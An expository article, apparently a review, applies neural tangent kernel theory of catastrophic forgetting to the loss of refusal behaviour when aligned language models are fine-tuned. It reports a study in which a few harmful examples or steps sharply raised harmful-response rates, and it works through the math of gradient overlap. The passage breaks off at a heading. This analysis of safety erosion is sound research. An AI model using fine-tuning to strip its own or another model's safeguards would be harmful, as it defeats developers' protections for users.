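# Neural tangent kernel analyses of forgetting and the loss of safety training in fine-tuned language models

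## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the linear approximation of a network

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers first set by training on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training that starts from those weights and uses a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering legal questions or writing in a house style. In the usual supervised form, each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and training raises the log-probability of each token in that response. The training algorithm is a version of gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction in weight space that reduces the loss (the measure of error) fastest and takes a small step that way.

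Developers of chat models also use fine-tuning to instil safety behaviour. They train the model on example answers and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. The most visible result is that the model refuses some requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Safety erosion is the weakening of safety behaviour by later fine-tuning.

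Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which takes less. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx. Training changes only A and B. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. On GPT-3, where the full dimension is 12,288, a rank of one or two was enough, and the file that stores an adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA is now a standard way to fine-tune, and Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, describe exponential growth in research on it.

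Training a network on new data can damage what it learned before. Researchers usually call this catastrophic forgetting and commonly trace it to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) measure it through drift, the change in a model's outputs on old inputs after training on new data.

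Safety training turned out to be easy to damage in this way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of responses with the worst possible score from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and, after only five gradient steps, from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. Harmless data did less damage, but one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi and colleagues suggested that catastrophic forgetting or a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness might explain the harmless case, but did not decide between them.

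If forgetting is the cause, it would be useful to predict which old outputs the new data will change, and by how much. Theory developed since 2018 provides this calculation, assuming that the network's gradients hardly change during training. If fine-tuning instead builds new internal features, measurements taken at the starting weights become less predictive as training continues.

### From gradients to a kernel

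For an input x, a network with weights w computes an output f(x; w), a single number such as the score it gives to one particular next token. The gradient ∇f(x; w) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. The gradient serves as a feature vector for x, describing the input by how sensitive the output is to each weight.

Near the starting weights w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output:

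f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The right-hand side is the linearized model. It is linear in the weights but still a complicated function of x, because the gradient depends on x through the whole network.

Now train for one step on a new example u with target y, using the squared loss ½(f(u; w) − y)². Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by η (y − f(u; w₀)) ∇f(u; w₀). Putting that movement into the expansion gives the change in the output on any other input x:

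change in f(x) ≈ η × (y − f(u; w₀)) × [∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(u; w₀)]

The first factor is the step size, and the second is the residual, the gap between the target and the model's prediction before training. The third is the kernel K(x, u), the inner product of the two gradients.

Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of its output on input u is (3, 1), the learning rate is 0.01, and the prediction on u is one unit too low. The gradient's inner product with itself is 10, so one training step on u raises f(u) by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. An old input with gradient (2, −1) has an inner product of 5 with u's gradient, so its output rises by 0.05 even though the step trained only on u. A second old input, with gradient (−1, 3), has an inner product of zero with u's gradient, so its output does not change.

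Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and the name is usually shortened to NTK. When researchers compute it at the starting weights of an actual network, they call it the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the definition works at any weights, including those of a pre-trained model, which is why it can be applied to fine-tuning.

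If the gradients stay fixed, the one-step rule holds for every step and the steps add up. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write out the result for squared loss. With X for the training inputs, Y for their targets and t for training time, the linearized output on any x is

f(x; w₀) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK(X, X)t)) (Y − f(X; w₀))

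Every term in this expression is known before training starts, so one can use it to predict how training will change the network's outputs on old inputs. Applying the expression to two tasks in sequence gives the formula for forgetting.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language model training uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight. Early in training, Adam roughly follows only the sign of each gradient entry. Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for that case, ∇f(x; w₀) · sign(∇f(u; w₀)). They also cite a concurrent result that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

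### Why very wide networks stay near the approximation

A Taylor expansion of any smooth function is accurate close to its starting point, so a network should closely match its linearization early in training. Jacot and colleagues proved the stronger result that, as the hidden layers of a randomly initialized, suitably scaled network grow infinitely wide, its kernel converges to a fixed limit and stays constant throughout training. In their simulations, the kernel of a network 500 units wide had visibly grown after 200 steps, while at a width of 10,000 it had barely moved.

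Lee and colleagues showed that, for squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the largest gap between a network's outputs and those of its linearized model shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, and so does the change in the kernel. They also found close agreement in real training, including for a wide residual network (a standard image architecture) trained on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The gap grew with the size of the dataset and fell with width. It could also become much larger late in training under cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, because some outputs then keep growing without limit.

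The reason for the effect is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of m units, an example Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) work through in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*. The output is a sum over the units divided by √m. Each entry of the gradient therefore has size about 1/√m, and since there are m entries, the gradient's length does not depend on the width. The second derivatives, collected in a matrix called the Hessian, measure how fast the gradient changes. Each weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is diagonal, and its norm is the size of its largest entry, about 1/√m. Widening the network therefore reduces the curvature without changing the gradient's length. Many small weight changes still add up to a finite change in the output, although each unit's behaviour changes little.

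### Why output scale matters too

Width is only one route to this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model trains like its linearization if its output starts near zero and one multiplies that output by a large enough constant. A model whose output is a thousand times larger needs only about a thousandth of the underlying change to reach the same target, and over so short a path the gradient has no room to turn. For squared loss their criterion is that the following quantity be much smaller than one:

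κ = (distance from initial outputs to targets) × (size of the Hessian) / (size of the gradient)²

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a two-layer network, if the sum over m units is scaled by 1/√m, κ goes to zero as m grows and the network approaches its linearization. If the sum is scaled by 1/m instead, the bound on κ does not go to zero, and the units keep moving and reorganizing however large m is. So a very large model does not necessarily have a constant kernel.

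Liu and colleagues object that rescaling poorly explains the original infinite-width result, because rescaling shrinks the first factor of κ, the distance to the targets, whereas width shrinks the Hessian and leaves that distance unchanged. The objection seems right, and it is useful for thinking about fine-tuning, where the distance to the targets varies a great deal from run to run. The initial distance is small when a model trains on text it already predicts well and large when it trains to comply with requests it now refuses.

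Chizat and colleagues doubted that the linear approximation explains why neural networks work so well. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy in ordinary training and 61.7% in linearized form. A widened residual network reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap is an optimization problem, because the linearized networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data. All of these networks started from random weights, so their gradients did not reflect any pre-training.

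### Defining lazy training and feature learning by measurement

Chizat and colleagues call training "lazy" when the paths of the real model and its linearization stay close until training stops. Malladi and colleagues split this idea into two conditions that they tested on language models, and found that both hold for some tasks and fail for others. The first condition is that each step changes the outputs as the first-order expansion predicts. The second is that the gradient on a fixed input stays approximately what it was before training. Both are necessary, because a small enough learning rate makes every step nearly linear, even in a run that ends with completely different gradients.

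In what follows, the lazy regime means training in which output gradients barely change, so that the linearized model describes the whole run. Feature learning means training that changes the gradients and internal representations enough for the starting kernel to stop describing the run. Two measurements tell them apart:

- The error of the linearized model: train the network, then compare its outputs with those that the expansion around w₀ gives.
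- The change of the kernel: compute the matrix of kernel values on a fixed set of inputs before and after training, and compare the two matrices.

For the second measurement, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use a kernel distance equal to one minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices. This distance is zero when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores uniform growth of the kernel, such as Jacot and colleagues saw in their narrower network. Such growth acts like a higher learning rate and leaves the pattern of which inputs affect which unchanged. The first measurement is still needed because this growth makes predictions from the starting kernel too small.

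The kernel distance showed clear feature learning in standard image networks trained from random initial weights. The kernel changed rapidly over the first few epochs (passes through the data), and after three to four epochs it outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. It then changed at a slow, steady rate. Fort and colleagues also trained networks normally for a while and then switched to linearized training. Once the normal phase had covered 15% to 45% of the training time, linearized training for the remainder did as well as full training. Fine-tuning also starts from weights produced by long ordinary training, which gives some reason to expect it to be lazier than training from scratch. The analogy is loose because fine-tuning changes the data, whereas those networks continued training on the same data.

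The lazy and rich regimes are better thought of as two ends of a range than as separate categories. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that even a range is too simple, and describes feature learning by how training changes the geometry of a network's internal representations. A change in the kernel shows that the network's features changed, but not which ones.

### Why a short distance in weight space is not enough

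Liu and colleagues show that a network's tangent kernel is exactly constant if and only if the network is linear in its weights. If the Hessian norm stays below ε within a distance R of the starting weights, the kernel changes by at most an amount proportional to ε × R. A run of five gradient steps that hardly moves the weights is therefore not necessarily lazy, because the bound depends on the Hessian norm as well as the distance.

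Whether a change in the weights is "small" also depends on how it is measured. In a wide network, each weight may move by about 1/√m, while the total Euclidean distance, which enters the bound, does not shrink with width. For example, the five-step Llama run of Qi and colleagues used a version of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00005, so each weight could move by roughly 0.00025 at most. That sounds negligible, but if all seven billion weights moved that far, the total distance would be about 21.

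A short path that produces a large change in behaviour shows that the gradient along the path is steep, but not whether it is constant. Liu and colleagues separate steepness from constancy by passing the output of a very wide network f, whose kernel is constant, through a fixed curved function φ. The weights and their changes are identical for f and φ(f), but the kernel of φ(f) equals the kernel of f times the square of φ's slope, and that slope varies with the output.

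Language models use a nonlinear function, the softmax, to turn raw scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their score difference rises from −3 to 0. The probability of the first token rises from about 5% to 50%, and the kernel for that probability grows about thirtyfold even if the kernel for the scores stays the same. A test of laziness on refusals can therefore give different results for probabilities and scores. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities avoids this problem because the softmax normalization cancels, leaving the difference between their raw scores.

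LoRA's small number of trainable weights is also no evidence that the kernel stays fixed. Liu and colleagues found that a narrow bottleneck layer, even a linear one, generally destroys the near-linearity of a wide network, and the product BA in LoRA passes through a bottleneck of width r. Their result does not apply directly, because LoRA keeps the full-width path W₀ beside the narrow one.

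## How gradient overlap between two tasks determines forgetting

The one-step rule gives the change in one old output after one training step on one new example. Fine-tuning takes many steps on many examples and can change many old outputs, so predicting its total effect requires adding up these changes. Doan and colleagues did this for a linearized model, and their main result, Theorem 1, is an exact formula for the total. One factor in the formula, the NTK overlap matrix, depends only on the angles between the gradients of the old data and those of the new data.

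### Forgetting as squared drift

Let w₀ be the weights at the end of training on the old task, and X₀ the old inputs. The model then trains on n further tasks, one after another, and has weights wₖ at the end of task k. For safety erosion the usual case is n = 1, with safety training as the old task and a single fine-tuning run as the new one. The drift is a list of numbers, one for each old input:

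drift = f(X₀; wₙ) − f(X₀; w₀)

Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in the model's outputs on the old task's examples. If the model had fitted its old targets exactly, this sum equals the squared error it now makes on them. Otherwise, the sum also counts changes that bring an output closer to its target. It can also differ a lot from the loss of accuracy, because a classifier's scores can change substantially without altering which class scores highest.

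Now stack the gradients of the old inputs into a matrix G₀, with one row per input (or one row per input and output, if the model has several outputs). In the linearized model the drift is G₀ times the change in the weights, which gives Lemma 1 of Doan and colleagues:

forgetting = ‖G₀(wₙ − w₀)‖²

The double bars denote length. A large change to the weights causes no forgetting if it is perpendicular to every gradient from the old task, while a small change can cause a lot if it is parallel to a long gradient from that task.

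Doan and colleagues take the gradients at the network's random initial weights. This choice makes no difference if the gradients never change, but it matters for a pre-trained model. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) re-derive the case of a single new task with every gradient taken at w₀, the weights after training on the old task. Their version needs the new task's inputs and targets but no training on them, so one can compute it before the first step of fine-tuning.

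### Where a new task moves the weights

Lemma 1 contains the final weights wₙ, which are unknown until training ends. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) solves for them by treating each new task as a regression that starts from the previous task's solution.

Let Gₖ be the gradient matrix of task k, and let rₖ = Yₖ − f(Xₖ; wₖ₋₁) be its residual. Training looks for a weight change d that makes up this difference without moving too far. It minimizes

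‖Gₖd − rₖ‖² + λ‖d‖²

The penalty, with strength λ, applies to the distance from the previous task's final weights and not to the distance from zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives (GₖᵀGₖ + λI)d = Gₖᵀrₖ. The matrix on the left has a row and a column for every weight, which is hopeless for a model with billions of them. A standard identity moves the inverse to the other side of Gₖᵀ:

d = Gₖᵀ(GₖGₖᵀ + λI)⁻¹rₖ

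The matrix to invert now has one row per training output, so a hundred examples with one output each need only a 100-by-100 inverse. It also contains GₖGₖᵀ, which is the kernel K(Xₖ, Xₖ). Multiplying d by the gradient of any input x gives the recursion that Bennani and colleagues prove as their Theorem 1:

f(x; wₖ) = f(x; wₖ₋₁) + K(x, Xₖ)[K(Xₖ, Xₖ) + λI]⁻¹rₖ

With λ = 0, this is Lee and colleagues' formula for a linearized network in the limit of infinite training time. A network with more weights than data can fit the new task exactly in many ways. Each gradient descent step is a combination of the new examples' gradients, so the movement d lies in the space those gradients span, and training reaches the exact fit closest to the starting weights. The new task can therefore change old outputs only to the extent that the old examples' gradients overlap with this space.

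### The overlap matrix and Theorem 1

To separate that overlap from everything else, Doan and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into two sets of perpendicular directions and a set of lengths. For the gradients of task k it reads

Gₖ = UₖDₖVₖᵀ

The columns of Vₖ are perpendicular unit directions in weight space that together span the task's gradients. Dₖ is diagonal and holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the task's outputs respond to movement along each direction. The columns of Uₖ describe which examples respond, and in what proportion. Substituting this into the formula for d gives d = VₖMₖrₖ, where

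Mₖ = Dₖ(Dₖ² + λI)⁻¹Uₖᵀ

Adding the movements of all the later tasks and putting the total into Lemma 1 gives Theorem 1:

forgetting = ‖ Σₖ U₀D₀OₖMₖrₖ ‖², with Oₖ = V₀ᵀVₖ

The sum runs over the later tasks, k = 1 to n. Oₖ is the NTK overlap matrix between the old task and task k. Its entries are the inner products of the two tasks' unit directions, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two gradient subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each subsequent angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. A cosine of one means that the tasks share a direction, and if every cosine is zero, training on the new task leaves all the old task's outputs unchanged.

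The factors in the product act in order from right to left. The residual rₖ is what the model has yet to learn from the new task. Mₖ, the regularized inverse, converts the residual into a change in the weights. Oₖ keeps the part of that change that lies in the old task's gradient subspace, and D₀, the singular values of the old (or "source") task, scales each component of that part by how sensitive the old outputs are to it. U₀ distributes the result over the individual old inputs without changing its length, so one can drop U₀ when computing total forgetting.

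The overlap matrix Oₖ does not include gradient lengths. It gives a direction in which the new gradients barely extend the same weight as their main direction, and only D₀ and Mₖ distinguish the two. Hidekel and Raviv use the same name, NTK overlap matrix, for the cross-task kernel K(X₀, Xₖ), which equals U₀D₀OₖDₖUₖᵀ and so includes the lengths. The two matrices can rank pairs of tasks differently, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

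Along a direction with singular value s, Mₖ multiplies the residual by s/(s² + λ), or by 1/s when there is no penalty. So the weaker the new gradient, the further the weights must move to produce the required change in output, and the more they can change the old outputs. The opposite holds for a single training step, where a shorter new gradient means a smaller kernel value and a smaller change in every old output. Short gradients on the new data therefore suggest less forgetting in a brief run, but not in one that continues until the model fits its new targets. The penalty limits how much Mₖ can amplify the residual, because s/(s² + λ) never exceeds 1/(2√λ).

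### A model with two weights

Suppose the model has two weights and one old input, whose gradient is (2, 0). A single new example has gradient (cos θ, sin θ), which has length one and is at an angle θ to the old gradient. The residual is 1, and there is no penalty.

Raising the new output by 1 moves the weights by (cos θ, sin θ). The old output changes by the inner product of this movement with (2, 0), which is 2 cos θ, and forgetting is the square of that change, 4 cos²θ. In the terms of Theorem 1, the source singular value is 2, the overlap matrix is the single number cos θ, and both the regularized inverse and the residual are 1. Forgetting is 4 when the gradients point the same way, 1 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees the old output falls by 2 instead of rising by 2, but forgetting is again 4 because the change is squared.

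Forgetting also depends on the residual, the length of the new gradient, and the penalty λ. If the residual is 0, the weights do not move and forgetting is zero at every angle. With a residual of 0.5 and identical gradients, forgetting is 1, the same as with a residual of 1 at 60 degrees. If the new gradient has length 0.5 instead of 1, the weights must move twice as far, and forgetting at 0 degrees rises from 4 to 16. With the original unit gradient, a penalty of λ = 1 halves the movement and reduces forgetting to a quarter of its value without the penalty.

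Doan and colleagues summarize their theory by saying that forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned. This is true if the residual and the gradient lengths stay the same, but they usually differ between real tasks. Bennani and colleagues treat the residual as a proxy for task similarity, because it is zero when the next task is identical to the last. Two tasks can therefore have similar gradients, which increases forgetting, and similar targets, which reduces it.

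### Several later tasks, and an error in the bound

Theorem 1 adds up the changes that each later task makes to the old outputs, keeping their signs, and then takes the squared length of the total. If two later tasks shift the old outputs in the same direction, they cause more forgetting together than the sum of what each would cause alone, whereas shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

From Theorem 1, Doan and colleagues derive an upper bound, Corollary 1, that is easier to interpret:

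forgetting ≤ s₀² Σₖ cₖ² ‖Mₖrₖ‖²

where s₀ is the largest singular value of the old task's gradients and cₖ is the largest cosine in the overlap matrix of task k. The last factor has a simple meaning. Vₖ consists of perpendicular unit directions, so ‖Mₖrₖ‖ is the distance that the weights travel during task k, for which Bennani and colleagues give the equivalent kernel formula. With a single later task, then, forgetting is at most the square of three numbers multiplied together: the greatest sensitivity of the old outputs, the closest alignment between the tasks, and the distance moved.

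The bound is correct for one later task, because the length of a matrix product applied to a vector cannot exceed the product of the separate norms. It can fail for two or more later tasks, because the proof replaces the squared length of a sum with the sum of the squared lengths. This drops the cross terms, so the result is too small when they are positive. For example, the same step would imply that (1 + 1)² is at most 1² + 1².

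A linear model with two weights provides a counterexample, which does not come from the paper. The model's output is the inner product of its weights with its input, so its gradient on an input is the input itself, and its kernel is exactly constant. Both weights start at zero and the old input is (2, 0), so the old output is 0. The first new task has the input (1, 1)/√2, a unit vector at +45 degrees, and the second has (1, −1)/√2, at −45 degrees. Both tasks have target 1.

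- Fitting the first new task moves the weights to about (0.71, 0.71). The output on the second task's input is still 0, because the two inputs are perpendicular, so its residual is still 1.
- Fitting the second new task moves the weights to about (1.41, 0), and the old output becomes 2.83. Forgetting is the square of this, which is 8.
- In the bound, s₀² is 4, each squared cosine is ½, and each task moves the weights by a distance of 1. The bound is 4 × (½ + ½) = 4, half of the true value.

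If the second target is −1 instead, the weights end at about (0, 1.41) and forgetting is zero. The bound is still 4, because it depends only on the sizes of the movements, not their signs.

Multiplying the right-hand side by n, the number of later tasks, makes the corollary correct. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of a sum of n vectors is at most n times the sum of their squared lengths. No smaller factor works in general, because forgetting is exactly n times the printed bound when the n new gradients are mutually perpendicular, all lie at the same angle to the old one, and all change the old output in the same direction. On a sequence of 15 tasks, the printed bound for the first task could therefore be too small by a factor of 14.

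The same step appears in Lemma 6 of Bennani and colleagues and carries over into their bound on the error that ordinary training leaves on earlier tasks. Their version also has a separate term for the error that remained on the old task before any later training, so the step needs a factor of n + 1. Theorem 1 and the recursion are equalities, so neither mistake affects them. Doan and colleagues' mistake also makes no difference for a single fine-tuning run after safety training, where n is 1. If a model goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, however, bounding each round separately and adding the bounds could understate the total.

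### Tests on trained networks

Doan and colleagues tested the link between overlap and forgetting on Rotated MNIST, a sequence of handwritten-digit classification tasks in which each task rotates the images by a different angle. Accuracy on earlier data dropped more when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix was higher, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory only loosely, because the largest eigenvalue describes only the closest pair of directions and the experiment measured accuracy rather than squared drift. Rotating the digits further also changes both the residual and the overlap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

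Hidekel and Raviv tested this more strictly by computing the entire predicted drift, including the residual and the inverse, and comparing it with the drift that training produced. On Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR-10, which divide the classes of an image dataset among successive tasks, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual drift was above 0.99. The networks were small; the larger had about 200,000 weights. When they froze a pre-trained image network and trained only a linear output layer, the prediction matched the outcome almost to numerical precision. Such a model is linear in its trainable weights, so the match was guaranteed, and these results test the algebra and the code more than any claim about deep networks.

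Cosine similarity also ignores magnitude, so a value of 0.99 means that the formula predicted the relative changes in the old outputs, but not necessarily their overall size. To predict the amount of forgetting, Hidekel and Raviv used a cruder measure, the overall size of the cross-task kernel K(X₀, Xₖ). Across 30 measurements on Split-MNIST, its rank correlation with the amount of forgetting was 0.88. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was only 0.36 (p = 0.053). They attribute the weaker result to the kernel changing more in convolutional networks. That may be right, but the full formula still predicted the pattern of drift on CIFAR-10, and kernel size leaves out the formula's residual and regularized inverse. These missing factors could explain as much of the difference as the changing kernel does.

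Hidekel and Raviv also tested how much the residual matters. They decomposed the drift on Split-MNIST along the eigenvectors of the old task's kernel and found that one of the 500 components carried 78% of its squared length. When they replaced the real residual with a random one of equal length and left both kernels unchanged, the predicted forgetting spread over the equivalent of 123 components, compared with 1.6 for the real drift. Which old outputs a new task will disturb therefore depends heavily on the particular errors that the new data correct, as well as on the kernel.

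Part of that contrast probably comes from the inverse. Real labels tend to vary along the strong directions of a kernel, whereas random labels put as much weight on the weak directions as on the strong ones, and the inverse amplifies the weak directions. Even so, the result is a reason to judge a fine-tuning dataset by what its targets require the model to change, as well as by its gradients.

### What the theory assumes

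Theorem 1 depends on a fixed kernel, squared loss, and training that continues until it reaches the regression solution.

Doan and colleagues checked the first of these by measuring how the kernel changed over sequences of tasks. On Split CIFAR it settled after one task, but on the MNIST sequences it kept changing. Bennani and colleagues found a similar pattern indirectly, by testing a method that stores old gradients and keeps new updates perpendicular to them. This method should prevent forgetting completely if the gradients never change. Recomputing the stored gradients after each task roughly halved the forgetting on Rotated MNIST, which implies that the stored ones had become outdated. On Split CIFAR-100 and on CUB200, a set of bird photographs, recomputing them made no difference. They explain this by the number of trainable weights per training example, which was 2 on the MNIST sequences,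 28 on Split CIFAR-100 and 1,166 on CUB200.

Whether a kernel stays fixed depends on the network and the training as well as the dataset, though. Hidekel and Raviv tracked the leading eigenvectors of the first task's kernel and found that they rotated by 26 degrees on average after four more tasks on Split-MNIST, and by 34 degrees on Split-CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR kernel was less stable in their networks. Neither set of measurements can be carried over to language models.

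Training to the regression solution is the easiest assumption to relax. If a run of plain gradient descent stops after time t, the formula of Lee and colleagues shows that only the middle factor of Theorem 1 changes. Without a penalty, the multiplier for a direction with singular value s becomes

(1 − e^(−ηs²t)) / s

in place of 1/s. Strong directions reach their final value early, while weak ones have hardly begun to move. For example, with ηt = 10 a new gradient of length 1 has moved the weights by almost the full distance of 1 for a residual of 1, whereas a gradient of length 0.1 has moved them by about 0.95 out of an eventual 10. Stopping early therefore acts much like a penalty with λ near 1/(ηt), and it restores the intuition that weak gradients do little harm in a short run. Runs of five or ten steps, such as those that damaged Llama's refusals, call for this version of the formula.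 Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Forgetting and Generalization in Continual Learning*, make the general case for it. They object that an analysis of fully trained models cannot describe how forgetting develops during training, and they follow the kernel's predictions through time instead.

The assumption of squared loss is harder to drop. Under cross-entropy, the residual at each step is the gap between the target and the probability that the model currently assigns to each token. The one-step rule still holds with this residual in place of the old one. But the probabilities depend on the outputs through the softmax, so the residual no longer shrinks along fixed directions at fixed rates, and the steps do not add up to a closed formula. Hidekel and Raviv list this among the limits of their predictor and name continual instruction tuning of language models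 as a case it does not cover. One can still simulate a linearized model's cross-entropy training step by step. The overlap matrix keeps its meaning in that calculation because every movement of the weights still lies in the span of the new gradients, but the simulated movement replaces Mₖrₖ.

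## How task similarity, width and feature learning change forgetting

Theorem 1 does not determine whether more similar tasks cause more forgetting, because similarity tends to increase the gradient overlap but shrink the residual. Later analyses of several linearized models determine which effect is larger, and other work studies networks whose features change during training.

### Why the most similar tasks need not cause the most forgetting

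Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, give a simple case. Each example in the old task has one counterpart in the new task with the same target y. The kernel between an example and its counterpart is a fraction ρ of the kernel of either one with itself, and the kernel between any other two examples is zero. The model starts with zero outputs and fits each task completely.

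- Fitting the old example raises its own output to y and its counterpart's output to ρy. The residual on the new task is then (1 − ρ)y.
- Fitting the counterpart moves the old output by ρ times that residual, which is ρ(1 − ρ)y.

The squared drift per example is therefore ρ²(1 − ρ)²y². It is zero at ρ = 0, where the tasks do not interact, and at ρ = 1, where the model has already learned the new task. It peaks at ρ = ½, and similarities of 0.1 and 0.9 cause the same amount of forgetting.

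Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved a more general result for linear models with more weights than data, assuming that one set of weights fits every task. Learning a second task then causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the two tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. If there is a single angle θ, the worst-case forgetting is ½cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), which peaks at 45 degrees. The factor cos²θ comes from the overlap and 1 − cos²θ from the residual.

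This contradicts the conclusion of Doan and colleagues that more aligned tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace the disagreement to a loose upper bound, Doan and colleagues' Corollary 1. The corollary uses only the largest cosine, which may belong to a direction that the old task has already fitted. Theorem 1 in the same paper includes the residual, so it is consistent with Evron and colleagues' result.

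Evron and colleagues assume that some set of weights fits both tasks, and this assumption matters a great deal for safety erosion. Suppose the new task has the same input as the old one but a target of −1 instead of 1. No weights fit both, the residual is −2 at full overlap, and forgetting is 4, more than any partial overlap would cause. Training a model to comply with requests it used to refuse is closer to this case than to the one they studied.

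The targets alone can also decide how much a model forgets. *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Karakida and Akaho, 2021) analyses networks in the lazy regime when both tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, so that only the correlation ρ between the two target functions varies. With plenty of data, the error on fresh inputs from the old task is proportional to 1 − ρ, so the most similar tasks cause the least forgetting. Small differences between the targets still cause some forgetting, because the similarity needed to avoid any loss on the old task approaches 1 as the datasets grow. Learning the old task first helps with the new one under much weaker conditions, and a correlation above ½ is enough if the old dataset is far larger than the new one.

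Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, combine the similarity of features and of targets in one formula. It applies to a very wide network that uses one output layer for both tasks and changes its weights as little as possible:

forgetting = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

Forgetting here is the squared error on the old training data, divided by the squared size of the targets. The formula treats the hidden layers as fixed and compares the output weights the network would learn from each task alone. The relevant-feature similarity γ_RF measures how much of those weights lies along feature directions that both tasks share. The rule similarity γ_rule measures how well the two sets of weights match along those directions. Forgetting is large if the tasks use the same features in different ways, and small if they use different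 features or use the same features in the same way.

To test this, Shan and colleagues built tasks from CIFAR-100 photographs with labels of 1, −1 or 0. They separately varied how many images two tasks shared, how many of the images with nonzero labels they shared, and how many labels flipped between tasks. The formula predicted forgetting accurately. The overlap between the input features, calculated without the targets, did not affect forgetting. This agrees with Hidekel and Raviv's result for random residuals.

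### When repeating tasks removes forgetting

Evron and colleagues also analysed long sequences of tasks, measuring forgetting as the average squared error on all tasks so far, scaled to be at most 1. If each task appears only once, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1 as the sequence gets longer. In the sequence they construct, consecutive tasks are so similar that each one moves the weights very little towards the common solution, but the last task is almost perpendicular to most of the earlier ones.

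Repeating the tasks prevents this. When training alternates between two tasks, the worst-case forgetting is 0.125 after one pass through both and about 0.009 after ten. For a large number of fits k, it is close to 1/(2e(k − 1)). The angle between the tasks that causes the most forgetting also falls, from 45 degrees after one pass to about 13 degrees after ten. Nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting at first, but it fades slowly because each fit brings the weights only slightly closer to the common solution.

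With three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, forgetting still falls to zero, but the upper and lower bounds on worst-case forgetting grow with the square of the number of tasks. If the order is random, the upper bound on expected forgetting does not depend on the number of tasks. Both guarantees require training to return to the old tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning does not return to the safety data, so the single-pass results apply to it.

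The guarantees also need the model to be linear in its weights. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, give a counterexample with only four weights and two tasks. The output is

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

Each task has one example, and any weights that fit both tasks must have u₁ of at least 2. But all the weights start at zero, and in both examples x₂ is much larger in magnitude than x₁, so the smallest change that fits either task alters only u₂ and v₂. Training can alternate between the tasks forever without moving u₁, and one of the tasks always has a large error. u₁ stays at zero partly because the derivative of the output with respect to u₁ is 2u₁x₁, which is zero when u₁ is zero.

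Schliserman and colleagues also prove that, for networks with smooth activation functions, repeated training does remove forgetting at an exponential rate if it starts close enough to weights that fit every task. They suggest that large pre-trained models may satisfy this condition, because they often have a small loss on new tasks before fine-tuning. This is plausible for tasks that resemble the pre-training data, but much less so for fine-tuning on answers that the model refuses to give, because the initial loss is large and no weights fit both the refusals and the new answers.

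### Sample size, width and training time

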